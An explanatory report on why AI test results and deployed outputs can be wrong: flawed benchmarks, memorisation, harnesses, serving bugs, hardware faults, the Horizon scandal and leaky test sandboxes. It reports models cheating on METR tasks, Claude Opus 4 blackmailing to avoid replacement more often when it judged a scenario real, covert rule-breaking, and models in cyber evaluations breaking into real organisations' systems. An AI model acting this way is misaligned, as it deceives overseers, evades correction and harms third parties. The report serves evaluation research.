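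People may also disagree about the right answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' mistakes in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the final labels, which two human raters had settled on after discussion. The raters had scored about 0.59 with each other before that discussion, so the models matched the final labels about as well as the raters had first matched each other.

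Operators can measure how often two models give the same wrong answer to the operators' own questions, but they need reference answers. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, this happens on about 3.3 per cent of questions. A set of 300 marked questions would contain only about ten such errors, so the estimate would be rough.

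## Audits of the tests and of behaviour under test

To count a system's mistakes, or the mistakes that two systems share, evaluators need questions with reference answers and a way to mark the outputs against them. In 2026 several organisations audited well-known AI test sets and found that the reference answers or the marking programs were often wrong.

Such faults limit what a test can establish. If 2 per cent of the reference answers in a set of 3,000 are wrong, a system that makes no mistakes will appear to fail about 60 times. Testers could not use that set to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, even though it has enough questions. A marking program that is too lenient passes wrong outputs and makes the system look better than it is.

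### Coding tests that fail correct work

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the repair. The marking program then runs tests that the model has not seen, and its code must pass all of them. Three engineers checked each problem before the set came out in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company picked because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In 49 of the 82, the tests required a detail that correct code did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was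 not in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent is the error rate for the audited problems only. A test that rejects correct work makes a problem look hard, so auditors who start with the hard problems will find many such tests. The rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4 per cent if the other 362 problems were all sound, and higher if any were faulty. Choosing problems that a model failed is also a poor way to find lenient tests, since models tend to pass those.

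OpenAI at first recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of those broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The company based its estimate of about 30 per cent on these two counts, which are 27.4 and 34.1 per cent of all 731 tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July.

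This estimate applies to the whole public set, but it omits any faults that the filter missed. The two reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion.

A model that passes 80.3 per cent of the tasks fails 144. If 200 of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. The engineers considered such tests the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent-assisted review. In other cases the model may have guessed the missing requirement or remembered it.

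### Answers the model has already seen

OpenAI suspected that GPT-5.2 was relying on memory when it solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that the setting had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned from published release notes.

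OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the exact fix or details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem given only its ID number. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the results show that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores.

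Operators of an isolated system can avoid this kind of recall by writing test questions from their own unpublished records, as long as nobody has trained the model on those records.

### Errors in expert mathematics and customer service tests

Experts also make mistakes when they write test problems. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that specialists wrote and checked for the research organisation Epoch AI. A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, the revised set corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch therefore changed or removed 42 per cent of the original 350 problems, counting faults of any kind. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part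 of it, which is a separate reason for caution about its models' scores.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, met the same problem with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. On the 26 sound tasks, the systems were more accurate and their stated confidence matched their results better. When the answer key is wrong, a system that is confident and correct looks overconfident.

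| Test set | What the auditors reviewed | Faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, which o3 often failed | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public part | 286 of 731 tasks, which a filter had flagged | 200 or 249 | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | The full set of 350, with AI assistance | 147 | 42% |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | All 50 | 24 | 48% |

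Difficult or complicated tasks are also hard to check, so a set of simple factual questions may well have fewer errors. Operators who build their own test can first check every question on which the system and the answer key disagree, which will expose many wrong reference answers. They also need to check a random sample of the agreements, because the system and the key may share a mistake.

### The software around the model

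A harness is the program that gives a model its test questions, lets it use tools, and collects its answers. Changing the harness can change the same model's score. For example, when a long session produces more text than the model can handle, the harness determines what stays in the prompt. A model that has to work out the rules of puzzle games might score, say, 60 per cent with a standard harness that drops the oldest text, and 90 per cent with its developer's own harness, which keeps a summary of the rules found so far.

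Both scores would be correct. The lower one would be better for comparing models on equal terms, and the higher one would show what the model can do with software designed for it. An operator who ran the model with different software could not assume it would achieve either score. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness for each benchmark and warn that other harnesses could give quite different results.

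Limits on time and length also affect scores. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model use up to a million tokens per problem and run Python programs as it works. A model with identical weights would probably score much lower on a small offline machine that allows only a few thousand tokens and no programs.

Before relying on its own harness for *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety used it to reproduce a score that OpenAI had published for GPT-5.4. The match suggests that the harness works as intended, but any faults in the benchmark would affect both scores. The Center also documented its hardware, which can affect coding results.

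### Runs that break the rules

Testers also have to decide what to do when a model gets the right result by cheating. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) calculated three values for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
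|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 40 hours a week, the lowest of these is less than two days' work and the highest is nearly seven weeks'. The first method assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks if it had kept to the rules, and the last assumes that it would have succeeded at all of them. Leaving the runs out avoids both assumptions, but it also leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data, so the interval extends to more than five working years.

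METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is still the most useful choice for someone who wants to hand work to the model, since a result obtained by breaking the rules is not the work they asked for. But this choice may badly understate what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

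Testers have sometimes left the answers where the system could find them. Rabanser and colleagues found three leaks in their own set-up for GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves web browsing and files. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that a file accessible to the system contained the question and its correct answer. Some systems also went directly to websites that hosted the answers. The third leak was the benchmark's name, which appeared in the paths of attached files. The researchers closed all three leaks and published new results. Some testers have wrongly assumed that their machines were disconnected. A system on a machine that really was disconnected could not reach the websites, but it could still read the answer file.

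### Signs that a model recognises a test

A benchmark's name in a file path gives a model a strong hint that it is being tested. Researchers call signs that a model has recognised a test "evaluation awareness". The term describes what a model writes or does and need not imply anything about consciousness.

Researchers can measure how well a model tells tests from real use by asking it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished them with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, and people scored 0.92. Researchers can also count how often a model remarks on being tested without being asked. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit.

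The two figures measure different things, and neither is the true rate of recognition. Asking the question may raise a suspicion the model would not otherwise have had, while counting remarks misses any recognition the model does not state. Both figures also depend heavily on how realistic the tests are, and newer models may give quite different results.

There is some evidence that AI systems behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional workplace where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it had written that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it had written that the situation was a test. This comparison does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else about a run could have influenced both the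 belief and the behaviour.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, edited a model's written reasoning. Covert rule-breaking became less common when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when the researchers removed such thoughts. Anthropic weakened the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that accompany awareness of being tested, and bad behaviour rose somewhat in some cases. These results are evidence that such awareness affects behaviour, though the interventions might have disturbed the models in other ways. All of these experiments concerned misconduct in invented scenarios. They did not measure whether a model copies dates or answers factual questions less accurately outside a test, and there is less reason to expect that it would.

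Test results could mislead even if a model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of ordinary prompts, recognises 90 per cent of test prompts as tests, and never misbehaves on those it recognises. In 3,000 test prompts it will misbehave about three times instead of 30, so the testers will underestimate the rate by a factor of ten. Operators who control everything that enters an isolated system can reduce this risk by taking test questions from real work and mixing them with ordinary requests.

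### Twelve measures of reliability

A single accuracy score also doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues studied this in agents, models that can use tools and take several steps to finish a task. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 tasks of GAIA and the 26 sound τ-bench tasks. Each agent tried every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and changed the format of the data.

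They defined twelve metrics under four headings, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The ranges below come from Princeton University's leaderboard.

| Heading | Metric | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same success or failure on every run | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Same mix of actions | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Same order of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68–0.81 |
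| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when formats change | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Higher confidence on successes than on failures (AUROC) | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score, which combines the previous two | 0.43–0.84 |
| Severity | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
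| | Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The first metric, outcome consistency, starts with *p*, the share of an agent's runs at a task that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in 9 runs out of 10 has *p* = 0.9 and scores 0.8² = 0.64 on that task. One that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

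With only five runs per task, the scores are slightly too high. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and its average score would be 0.2. For a task with *n* runs and a chance of success *p*, the expected excess is 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

An earlier version of the metric mistakenly gave a task a score of 0 unless all five of its runs agreed. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* used that version and reported scores of 30 to 75 per cent. These scores are not comparable with the corrected ones, but they can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome.

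The researchers' overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, while accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent. They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy had risen sharply. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The models' confidence did little to identify failures on τ-bench, where most models would have gained nothing by declining the tasks on which their confidence was lowest.

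### Has reliability really lagged accuracy?

On the leaderboard, the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable, and the two scores have a correlation of about 0.92 across all 15 agents. The gap between the accuracy and reliability trends depends partly on the scales. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and averages 0.93, so it has little room to rise. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 76 per cent smaller than the worst agent's for accuracy and 58 per cent smaller for reliability. Reliability still trails on this measure, but by much less than on the raw scores.

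Outcome consistency can also miss improvement. If an agent goes from succeeding in 1 run out of 10 on every task to succeeding in 9 out of 10, its score remains 0.64. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7 per cent, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than most of the others, largely because it fails so consistently. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards accuracy. An agent that always claims to be certain gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy, so the overall score partly measures accuracy again.

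The weights are also open to dispute. A review on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, recommended accepting an earlier version but objected that equal weights suit no particular use. A bank might care far more about a wrong payment than about an unpredictable computing bill. The reviewer also suspected that overlapping metrics count some qualities twice. On the leaderboard, two agents tie at 0.80, one with better robustness and the other with better consistency and predictability. Halving the weight of robustness would put the second agent ahead.

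Rabanser and colleagues left severity out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster, and they advise treating it as a separate requirement. This is reasonable, but it means that the overall score alone is not enough to justify approving a system. The severity scores depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o, and the predictability scores depend on the agents' own statements of confidence.

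Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect and that two with equal accuracy can differ in ways that matter. Operators can learn which tasks to keep from an agent that always fails on the same 40 per cent of tasks, but they cannot do this with an agent that fails 40 per cent of the time on every task. This justifies measuring consistency separately from accuracy, whether or not the claim about the trend holds up.

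The researchers acknowledge that none of the twelve metrics measures reliability in the engineering sense, because agents have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed mix of tasks. Pan and colleagues hold that a reliability claim needs both. They would also count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and a justified refusal to answer as a success.

Operators who use an isolated system for a fixed task can define what counts as failure and run their own test questions repeatedly. If a system succeeds in 90 per cent of independent runs on every question, it will answer a given question correctly five times in a row only 59 per cent of the time. A clinic that ran each question once would see a success rate of about 90 per cent but could not tell whether the same questions would fail the next day.

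## Case reports: wrong outputs from systems believed sound

In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, complained that its answers had become worse. The company's engineers could not at first tell these complaints from ordinary feedback, and they began investigating only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the decline to three overlapping faults in the software that ran the models, all of which the company's own tests had missed.

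### Three faults in serving Claude

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Company's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix on 4 September, on every platform by 18 September |
| Stray characters and broken code | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Most probable token dropped | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Change reversed for Haiku on 4 September and Opus on 12 September |

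The first fault was a routing error that sent 0.8 per cent of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers Anthropic was preparing for context windows of a million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can handle at once. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. A user's follow-up questions usually went to the same server as the first one, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18 per cent.

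The second fault came from a setting meant to make the servers faster. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the text, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Removing the fault took eight days.

The third fault traces back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token when picking the next one. To pick a token, a program first sorts the candidates by probability, and for Claude this work is spread over many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate sorting routine. For certain batch sizes and model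 set-ups, this routine sometimes returned completely wrong results. Switching on debugging tools could make the error appear or disappear.

Changing the batch size also causes harmless rounding differences, so an operator who saw the problem disappear in a batch of one might have dismissed it as rounding. Comparing token scores with a reference run would have been more informative, because losing a token that clearly scored highest produces a much larger difference than rounding usually does.

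Anthropic had relied on benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and it gives several reasons why these failed to catch the three faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still finish a test task and get credit for it. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. The company also admits that its evaluations were too noisy.

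Chance variation in test scores can hide a fault that affects few requests. If a model answers 90 per cent of test questions correctly when requests are routed correctly, but only 70 per cent when they go to the wrong server, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests lowers its average score by 0.16 percentage points. Two runs of 1,000 fresh questions each would typically differ by about 1.3 points by chance. In the worst hour the score would have fallen by 3.2 points. A test might have caught that drop if it had used the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that customers use.

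Users' reports, particularly those with specific examples, revealed problems that the tests had missed. The company has also replaced the approximate sorting routine with an exact one, which is slightly slower.

### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints rose again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes to the software around the model. None of them altered the weights, so comparing fingerprints of the weights would not have detected them.

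On 4 March the company lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program look frozen. Its tests had detected slightly worse results in much less time, and it judged the trade-off worthwhile. Many users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. It had misjudged how much the loss of quality would matter to users.

The change of 26 March introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the prompt so that the model can refer to why it made a particular edit. Engineers wanted to delete old reasoning once, when somebody returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program went on deleting it at every turn. The model repeated itself and chose odd tools because the reasons for its earlier steps were no longer in the prompt.

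This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most staff sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Afterwards they had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty change along with the related code. Only Opus 4.7 found the bug, but one bug is weak evidence of how well either model reviews code in general.

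The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, reports that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions, and that the company's first replies caused anger by implying that users were largely to blame. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Anthropic says that it never deliberately degrades its models, though the change of 4 March did knowingly give up some quality for speed.

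The published measurements of the decline are not equally useful. The head of one security firm said his team had measured a 47 per cent fall in code quality. Nolan also cites figures from Veracode, which found security flaws in 52 per cent of the tasks it gave Opus 4.7, 51 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 50 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. These figures are nearly equal and compare different models, so they are not evidence that Claude Code got worse in March. Anthropic's account of the bugs is better evidence. The developer Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded from it that the complaints had been about real problems but that the models themselves were not at fault.

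An isolated installation would have received these changes later and all together, when its operators carried in a new version. It would also have fewer users to notice a fault. If 30 hospital staff each sent ten requests a day, a fault affecting 0.8 per cent of requests would spoil two or three answers a day in total, and each person affected might blame an awkward question.

### The same weights on different hosts

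The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies sell access to copies running on their own machines. Few customers can run such a model themselves. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that the smallest recommended installation of Kimi K2 for long prompts needs 16 graphics chips. Customers cannot see whether a host is running the current version, a compressed copy or a cheaper substitute. Moonshot AI said in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check.

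Moonshot's test concerns tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other software, for example to search the web. Each test item consists of a conversation and a list of available tools. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* republishes 2,000 of these items, half of the original set, averaging about 4,300 characters each.

The first measure is how closely the host's copy matches Moonshot's own service in when it calls a tool. If the official service calls a tool in 100 conversations and the host does in 90, they might have 80 of those conversations in common. The score, called F1, is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two totals, which here is 160/190, or 0.84. Moonshot treats about 0.73 as the lowest acceptable score. The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of tool calls that have the required form. The official service may also be wrong, so agreeing with it does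 not prove that calling a tool was the right decision.

The differences can be very large. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer sent 4,000 test requests to Kimi K2 running on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

| Set-up | Tool calls attempted | Invalid | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service | 1,286 | 0 | 1,286 |
| Moonshot's faster service | 1,301 | 0 | 1,301 |
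| vLLM at first | 248 | 30 | 218 |
| vLLM after repairs | 1,325 | 318 | 1,007 |

The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt. The marker signals that the user has finished and a reply should begin. Without it, the model often continued the conversation as plain text. Moonshot's software had a setting to add the marker, but for security reasons vLLM passed on only settings listed explicitly in the model's files, so it dropped this one without a warning. The engineer found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending the finished text to the model, after which most of the failures disappeared.

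There were two smaller causes. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and Moonshot's template then printed the list's programming code in the middle of the prompt. The program that read the model's replies also required names in the form `functions.search:2` and threw away an otherwise valid call labelled `search:2`. The model was more likely to use the short form when older messages contained it, so Moonshot's service renames the calls in those messages before the model processes them.

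After the repairs, the F1 score was 0.84, but nearly a quarter of the tool calls were still invalid. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service has an extra program, the Enforcer, that prevents the model from writing the name of an unavailable tool. The perfect record in the table is therefore partly due to the Enforcer, which customers who download only the weights do not get.

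Wrong settings were another common cause. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says many of the poor scores reported by users arose because hosts or testers chose the wrong temperature or the wrong limits on which tokens the model may pick. The company began enforcing the right values on its own service, then found widespread differences at other hosts that these settings did not explain. It now publishes six checks, though the coding test is not open to others. One check uses long mathematical answers because short tests can miss the effects of compression and faults in stored intermediate results. Running all six took about 15 hours on 16 GPUs.

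OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had the same problem as Kimi. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* reports an analysis from soon after the model's release, in which it scored 6.3 percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond through Amazon's service than through the best host. Scores later improved. Price is little help to customers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that most hosts charged within 5 per cent of the developer's price, even though speed and maximum prompt length varied.

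A service may run a different model from the one it advertises. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to a fixed set of questions. One service sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, described itself as Gemma 4 and split text into tokens as Gemma 4 does. Another, sold as Kimi K2.5, answered like the older Kimi K2. This did not prove a substitution, because copies of K2.5 from three other hosts gave the same kind of answers once the testers turned off the model's reasoning.

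A detectable difference does not necessarily make a model's answers worse. *Ventor-QTest* measured how far several hosted versions of the DeepSeek model diverged and found little relation between this divergence and their accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

An organisation that installs an open model on an isolated machine is hosting the model itself, and can make any of these mistakes. It can also use the same remedy, because Moonshot's expected results come with the test set. Staff can carry both across the air gap and compare the model's results with the expected ones offline.

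### Processors that miscalculate

In 2021 engineers at Google and at Facebook, now Meta, separately described processors that gave wrong results without reporting an error, a failure known as silent data corruption. Programmers normally assume that a processor either calculates correctly or stops with an error.

Facebook's engineers traced the loss of files from a database to a single faulty core, one of the many calculating units in a processor. Before unpacking a compressed file, the software calculated how large it should be. For some files the core gave a size of zero, so the software treated them as empty and did not write them. The core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> as 0 instead of 156, but gave the correct 142 for 1.1<sup>52</sup>. Meta has said that such errors can take months of engineers' time to trace.

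In one of Google's examples, a faulty core encrypted data incorrectly but made the matching error when decrypting, so a test that did both on that core recovered the original text and missed the fault. Decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish. Repeating a calculation is a much better check when the second run uses different hardware.

Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Facebook had found hundreds of faulty processors in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Alibaba later tested more than a million processors and reported in 2023 that 3.61 in 10,000 were faulty. The definitions and tests differ, but all three figures suggest that faults are rare on any one machine and routine in a large data centre. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, an operator with four processors has about a 0.4 per cent chance of owning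 a faulty one, while a company with 10,000 should expect ten.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics chips. During one 54-day period, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. That count excludes corruption that did not interrupt training. Google wrote in 2023 that it expected silent data corruption to affect the training of its Gemini models every week or two.

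In a 2025 paper, Jeffrey Ma and colleagues at Harvard and Amazon trained language models on machines that Amazon had removed from service for giving wrong results, and on healthy machines with otherwise identical calculations. Most of the errors were small, but some of the training runs ended with different weights, and in some the model's error rate jumped. The developer's signature on the weights would not reveal this damage, just as it would not reveal a backdoor from poisoned training text.

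Meta routinely tests its machines in two ways. It runs a long set of calculations with known answers while a machine is out of service for maintenance. It also runs very short tests alongside normal work, which reach machines sooner but have less time on each. Both can miss a processor core that fails only with certain numbers or at certain temperatures.

Engineers can add a running check to matrix multiplication, an idea that dates from the 1980s and resembles Freivalds' test. For the earlier matrices *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], the columns of *A* add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this row by *B* gives (62, 72). The columns of the true product, [[19, 22], [43, 50]], also add up to 62 and 72. If a core returned 51 instead of 50, the second total would be 73 and the check would fail. Two errors in one column could cancel out, but the check works on the real data and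 adds little computation.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, built and run by Fujitsu, was the accounting system that the UK Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Most branches belonged to self-employed sub-postmasters, whose contracts made them responsible for missing money. When a branch held less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office usually demanded the difference and in many cases prosecuted. British courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly in cases brought by the Post Office itself.

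Some of the shortfalls existed only in Horizon. In October 2015 a sub-postmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a small outreach branch. Horizon recorded it four times, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Staff had corrected most of them one by one, but nobody had found the common cause.

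The Post Office's main check was to send auditors to count the cash and compare it with Horizon's total. This can show that the two figures differ but not which is wrong. The auditors treated Horizon's total as correct, and the sub-postmasters seldom had another complete record to compare it with.

The Post Office also falsely assured sub-postmasters, journalists and MPs that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely. Fujitsu's staff could insert and change transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing, as Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the High Court. That possibility alone should have ended the argument that only the sub-postmaster could have caused a shortfall.

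A group of 555 claimants finally exposed Horizon's faults by obtaining Fujitsu's own error records through a lawsuit. In December 2019, about twenty years after Horizon was introduced, the court found that the original version had not been "remotely robust". The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the others by statute in May 2024.

The law had made the accusations harder to contest. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 law had required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the requirement with effect from 2000. Defendants could still challenge a computer's records, but most of the evidence they needed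 was in logs that only Fujitsu and the Post Office could consult.

Even if a computer nearly always works, it may not be reasonable to presume that it worked in a particular prosecution, because prosecutors don't pick transactions at random. Suppose that a system serves 10,000 branches and creates a false shortfall in 1 out of every 10,000 monthly accounts. It is right 99.99 per cent of the time, but it will produce 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest staff cause another 24, a third of the branches under suspicion will be innocent.

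In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases that computers work correctly. It was inclined to treat evidence that software generates, such as accounts from the Post Office's Horizon system, differently from everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. The presumption still applied when the call for evidence closed in April 2025.

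### Test environments with an open connection

Nobody outside the Post Office had tested its assurance about who could access the system remotely. AI developers made a similar mistake in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into imaginary targets.

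Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model might have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, involving six runs and three models, in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, and Anthropic's staff believed this. The connection had been open all along because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Nobody had confirmed that it was closed before the tests began.

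The earliest of the three incidents took place in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the first signs of trouble that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Reading the records was therefore an effective check, but it came about three months after the first incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January. While collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, staff found it among further runs that had had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic scan to select 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

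Anthropic also changed its account of the models' behaviour. In July it had reported, based on the models' written reasoning, that they believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards this explanation despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' statements. A model's description of its surroundings can be wrong, like any other output. If the prompt wrongly states that there is no connection, the model may well repeat it.

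An unnoticed connection also matters to people who only want correct answers, because it contaminates their test and leaves their record of the inputs incomplete.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor network activity during the run. It also asks them to have the model itself look for a way out, under close human supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment.

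Testing isolation takes more than one attempt to connect. The failed request in the Raspberry Pi study ruled out only the route it took. Another program on the same machine may have permission to fetch updates. Operators can test each route from the inside and monitor traffic at the boundary from the outside, which works even if the configuration is not what they think it is. They need to repeat the tests after every change, since a technician may open a temporary connection and forget to close it.

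### Faults that nobody counted

Readers cannot work out from these reports how often such faults occur. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that is not the rate at which isolation failed, because it leaves out runs in which the connection was open but the model did no harm, and runs that the first search missed. The 16 per cent figure for Claude's misrouted requests covers only one model in one hour. Anthropic has not published comparable figures for the other two faults.

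Companies that investigate their errors and publish the findings may also look worse than those that do neither. Anthropic appears in several of these cases partly because it wrote detailed reports about them. Users' complaints are an equally unreliable count of errors, because people notice a Thai word in an English sentence far more easily than a plausible wrong date.

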